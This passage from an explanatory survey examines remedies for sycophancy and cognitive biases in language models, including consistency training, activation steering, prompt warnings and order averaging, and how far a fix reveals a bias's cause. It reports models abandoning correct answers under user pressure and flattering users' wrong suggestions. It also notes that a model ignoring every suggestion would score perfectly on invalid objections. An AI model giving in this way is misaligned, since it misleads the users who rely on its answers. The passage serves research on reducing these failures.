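| User's suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced several other biases but barely changed the effect of order. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because order bias involves no extra text that the model could learn to ignore.

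The gains are smaller in a stronger model. Irpan and colleagues found that the same training raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance to wrong suggestions from 86.0% to 89.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by about a point. They also note that the method assumes the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), consistency training increased sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. The paper advises developers to reduce sycophancy by other means first.

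Another side effect is that the model becomes less likely to follow helpful suggestions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added either the correct answer or another wrong one as a suggestion. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Ignoring every suggestion is the easiest way to satisfy the training objective.

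### Steering, prompts and averaging

Steering is a remedy that changes a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights. *CogBias* measured the average difference in activations between prompts that encourage a bias and prompts that warn against it, then subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reduced biased answers by 26–32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Llama's other abilities hardly declined, but Qwen lost 19 points on average across 25 other tests when steering targeted a judgment bias such as anchoring.

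Random directions reduced bias almost as much as the calculated ones, which had only a 1.6% advantage. In this experiment, steering may have worked mostly by disturbing the models' usual answers, so its success is poor evidence that the researchers had found where the bias is stored. By contrast, the directions that Gupta and colleagues used against misleading cues clearly outperformed random ones.

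Warnings in the prompt worked for some biases and not for others. In *CogBias*, they reduced the preference for the first option in opinion questions, improving a 100-point measure of independence from position by 40.5 points, but they lowered accuracy on judgment biases by 4.4 points. Telling a model to restate the anchor, as described earlier, had at most a small effect.

A user can correct for order effects by showing the model the options in every order and averaging the results. Two answers have two possible orders, but four options have 24 and ten documents have more than 3.6 million. PriDe avoids most of these repeated runs by estimating a model's preference for each option letter from a small sample of questions.

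### Why a cure need not match the cause

Averaging a judge's scores over both orders of the answers cancels its preference for the first one, whether that preference comes from the causal mask, the pretraining text or the tuning data. Order-invariant attention works equally well in all three cases. A correction therefore doesn't have to change whatever caused the bias.

Tuning can likewise suppress a bias that pretraining created. After consistency training, Gupta and colleagues reset the attention heads that carry cues. Resetting these heads still corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the effect of cues but left the pretrained mechanism in use.

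A failed cure is no better as evidence of what caused a bias. Consistency training on users' suggestions did not reduce the effect of order, but this doesn't prove that no training can. Yu and colleagues greatly reduced position bias in retrievers by spreading the relevant information evenly through the training documents.

A cure is good evidence about the cause only if it removes the suspected cause and changes little else. Most remedies instead add something that counteracts the bias. Researchers also need a control for the effect of further training in general. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, training without any cues reduced the effect of users' suggestions from 23 to 16 points, about a third of the reduction from consistency training.

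### When a suppressed bias returns

According to the survey by Song and colleagues, biases that developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge in another. Gupta and colleagues used consistency training with every cue at the start of the prompt. The training worked almost as well on new wordings in that position, but less well when the cue moved. The version that matches internal activations removed 82% of Llama's cue-following when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when an equally strong cue came after them. Training one version with cues in four positions made it work at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama this halved its effect at the start.

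This could matter in long conversations, where a user's latest objection always comes near the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test covers only a short exchange, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last through dozens of messages.

Later training can also make a bias return. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions for another 125 steps, the Gemma models lost 19–45% of their improvement. But the original Gemma model, which had no consistency training, also began to follow cues more, and subtracting this increase left no clear loss. The extra tuning seems to have encouraged cue-following in general, much as the 200 assistant examples did in the base model.

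Later training stages can therefore suppress a bias, but the result may hold only for prompts that resemble the training examples. It is unclear whether an early fix would last longer, because the evidence on early fixes is mixed and concerns other behaviour.

### Choosing a remedy for a model that gives in

Suppose that a model drops 32% of its correct answers when users object, as Olmo 3 7B did in Blank and colleagues' test. The developer has saved versions from every stage of training and can use them to decide what to try first:

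| Evidence on origin | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The rate rises during preference tuning, and other preference data prevent the rise | Replace the preference data |
| The rate is already high after instruction tuning, even with neutral examples | Add training on both valid and invalid objections |
| The base model already gives in as often in a format it can handle | Add the same training, and test changes to the pretraining text if the effect does not last |

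Olmo 3 fits the first row. Its rate was only 12% before preference tuning, and Blank and colleagues reduced it to 0.6% by tuning on part of the preference data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

The swap is useful for finding the cause of the bias, but it is a bad remedy because it teaches the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker model. Taking answers from many models, as the developers of Tülu 3 did, would be better. If Olmo 3 then responded to preference tuning as Tülu 3 did, its rate would stay near 12%, and its developer would need another remedy for the remaining bias.

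Ordinary consistency training could reduce the bias further, but might also teach the model to ignore users who are right. Gupta and colleagues cite an alternative that uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to prompts whose cues are right half the time. Models trained this way still performed well when the cue was right. The final test of any remedy should include valid corrections, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on invalid ones.
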